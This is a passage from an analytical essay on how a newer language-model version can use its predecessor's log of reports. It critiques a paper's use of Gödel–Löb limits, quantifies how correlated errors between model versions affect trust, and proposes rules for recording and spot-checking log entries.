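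*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) describes growing models in a way that would make the hierarchy apply almost directly. Each system Sₙ in a sequence S₁, S₂, S₃, … has a reasoning component Tₙ, and each component is contained in the next. U(n) is the probability that Sₙ solves a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

The main theorem is that the gains, U(n + 1) − U(n), tend to zero. The proof is short:

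1. Assume "capability preservation", which means that whatever Sₙ can solve, Sₙ₊₁ can still solve in the same way.
2. Then U(n) never falls as n grows.
3. Since U(n) is a probability, it can't exceed 1. A sequence that never falls and has an upper limit converges, so its steps shrink to zero.

This is correct, but we can infer little from it about any particular update. At most ten updates can each add 10 points or more. The theorem doesn't determine when these updates occur, so a thousand tiny gains could precede a jump of 50 points.

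An updated model would need the assumption in step 1 to rely on its predecessor's abilities, but the negative flips contradict it. The theorem also fails without this assumption, because a success rate could then alternate between 60% and 70% forever. Majumdar also bounds the gains of an idealised predictor that combines all hypotheses up to a certain complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes each one. No program can compute these lengths in general, so this predictor is not a trained model either.

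The logical part assumes that each Tₙ is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list. J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936 that any such theory has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. Majumdar concludes that Sₙ can't decide this sentence. The stated proof of this step is invalid, because it shows only that deciding the sentence is not among the tasks Sₙ solves by proof, and those are only some of the tasks Sₙ solves. A program that outputs "true" for every sentence gets Rosser's sentence right, because that sentence is true whenever the theory is consistent.

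One could repair the proof by assuming that Sₙ answers questions of logic only by proving things in Tₙ. But this treats the model's reasoning as derivation in a theory, and Majumdar gives no argument for doing so.

One can build a theory from a model by fixing the test conditions and taking as axioms all the sentences the model affirms. But if the model affirms both p and not-p, the theory proves every sentence, so it no longer describes a model that affirms only some of them. Löb's theorem limits only what a theory can prove, so a language model can still write "everything I have ever reported is true" whenever its training makes those words likely.

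The hierarchy does apply to log entries whose proofs a separate program has checked. An update to the model doesn't affect these entries, so version 2 can use them under the same rules as the theorem prover. For the remaining entries, the designers need estimates of how often version 1 was right.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose 98% of version 1's reports on some subject are true, and version 2 draws a conclusion from 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the log no longer supports it. For a 95% chance that all 20 are true, about 99.74% of version 1's reports would have to be true.

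Errors in a log are often not independent, because one faulty search tool can spoil every line from the same afternoon. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared fault has made all 20 reports false, and that otherwise each report is false independently with a probability of about 1%. Each report is still 98% reliable, but the chance that all 20 are true is now about 81%. If the reports were always either all true or all false, that chance would be 98%. However the errors are related, it can't fall below 60%, because the chance that at least one report is false is at most 20 times 2%, or 40%.

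Shared faults therefore make a long argument safer on average, but they also make any discovered mistake stronger evidence that other reports are false. In the example with the 1% fault, half of all false reports come from the fault. If version 2 finds that one of the 20 reports is false, the chance that each of the others is false rises from 2% to just over 50%.

Suppose the two versions answer the same yes-or-no questions, with version 1 right 90% of the time and version 2 right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, only version 1 is right on 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of questions, and only version 2 is right on 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%. They therefore disagree on 14% of questions, and version 1 is right in 4.5/14, or about 32%, of these. An agent that always believed the newer version would discard a true report in nearly a third of disagreements.

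This changes if the versions tend to make the same mistakes. The table keeps their accuracies at 90% and 95% and varies only how often both are wrong.

| Both are wrong on | They disagree on | Version 1 is right when they disagree | The shared answer is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of questions (independent errors) | 14% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 3% | 9% | 22% | 96.7% |
| 5% (version 2 errs only where version 1 does) | 5% | 0% | 94.7% |

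The more the two versions' errors overlap, the less weight version 1 deserves when they disagree, and the less their agreement confirms an answer. In the last row, answers on which both versions agree are slightly less reliable than version 2's answers in general.

The Gemma update shows the same effect. If the two versions' errors on MMLU-Pro were independent, their accuracies imply that the older version would be right on 35% of the questions that only one version answered correctly. The actual figure was 25%.

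Related models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. For two closely related Llama models, the rate was 97%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

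Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. A newer version that checks its predecessor's log is usually more accurate than the predecessor and related to it, so it may overrate the log in the same way.

Asking more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical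 range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

### Rules for the log

Every line should record which version wrote it and under what conditions. A useful line might read "version 1, temperature 0.6, no internet access, standard wording: marked p as known in 97 of 100 runs". Without these details, the designers can't tell whether version 2 no longer knows p or is only reacting to the format of the question. Each line should also list the earlier lines that version 1 could see when it wrote it, as Wang and colleagues do for the rules their agents retrieve. If one of those earlier lines turns out to be false, the designers can then find every later line that may have been based on it.

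Next, the designers should estimate reliability separately for each subject, by checking a random sample of lines against something other than a related model, because an overall average can mislead them. Suppose version 1 is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions about culture and version 2 on only 90%, the reverse of the earlier figures. If their errors are independent, version 1 is right in 68% of their disagreements about culture, even if version 2 is better at everything else.

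High reliability takes a lot of checking to establish. To rule out a reliability of 98% or less at the usual 5% level, the designers need 149 sampled lines with no mistakes. To establish the 99.74% needed for a conclusion from 20 reports, they need nearly 1,200.

They can't recheck everything, so they should start with the lines that could do the most damage. One rough measure is the chance that a line is false multiplied by the number of conclusions that rest on it. A line that is 99% reliable and supports 500 conclusions scores 5, while one that is 80% reliable and supports three scores 0.6, so they should check the more reliable line first. Where possible, they should check it against a source, a calculation or a formal proof rather than rely on version 2's agreement, which may only repeat version 1's mistake.

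Reports of ignorance need a version and a date, as they did in the hierarchy. There, ignorance at a later stage implied ignorance at every earlier one. This inference fails across model updates, because version 2 may have lost an answer that version 1 had. For the same reason, an old "I know p" doesn't show that version 2 knows p. After each update, the designers can ask the new version the questions that earlier versions answered with "I do not know" and log its answers as new entries, leaving the old entries unchanged.
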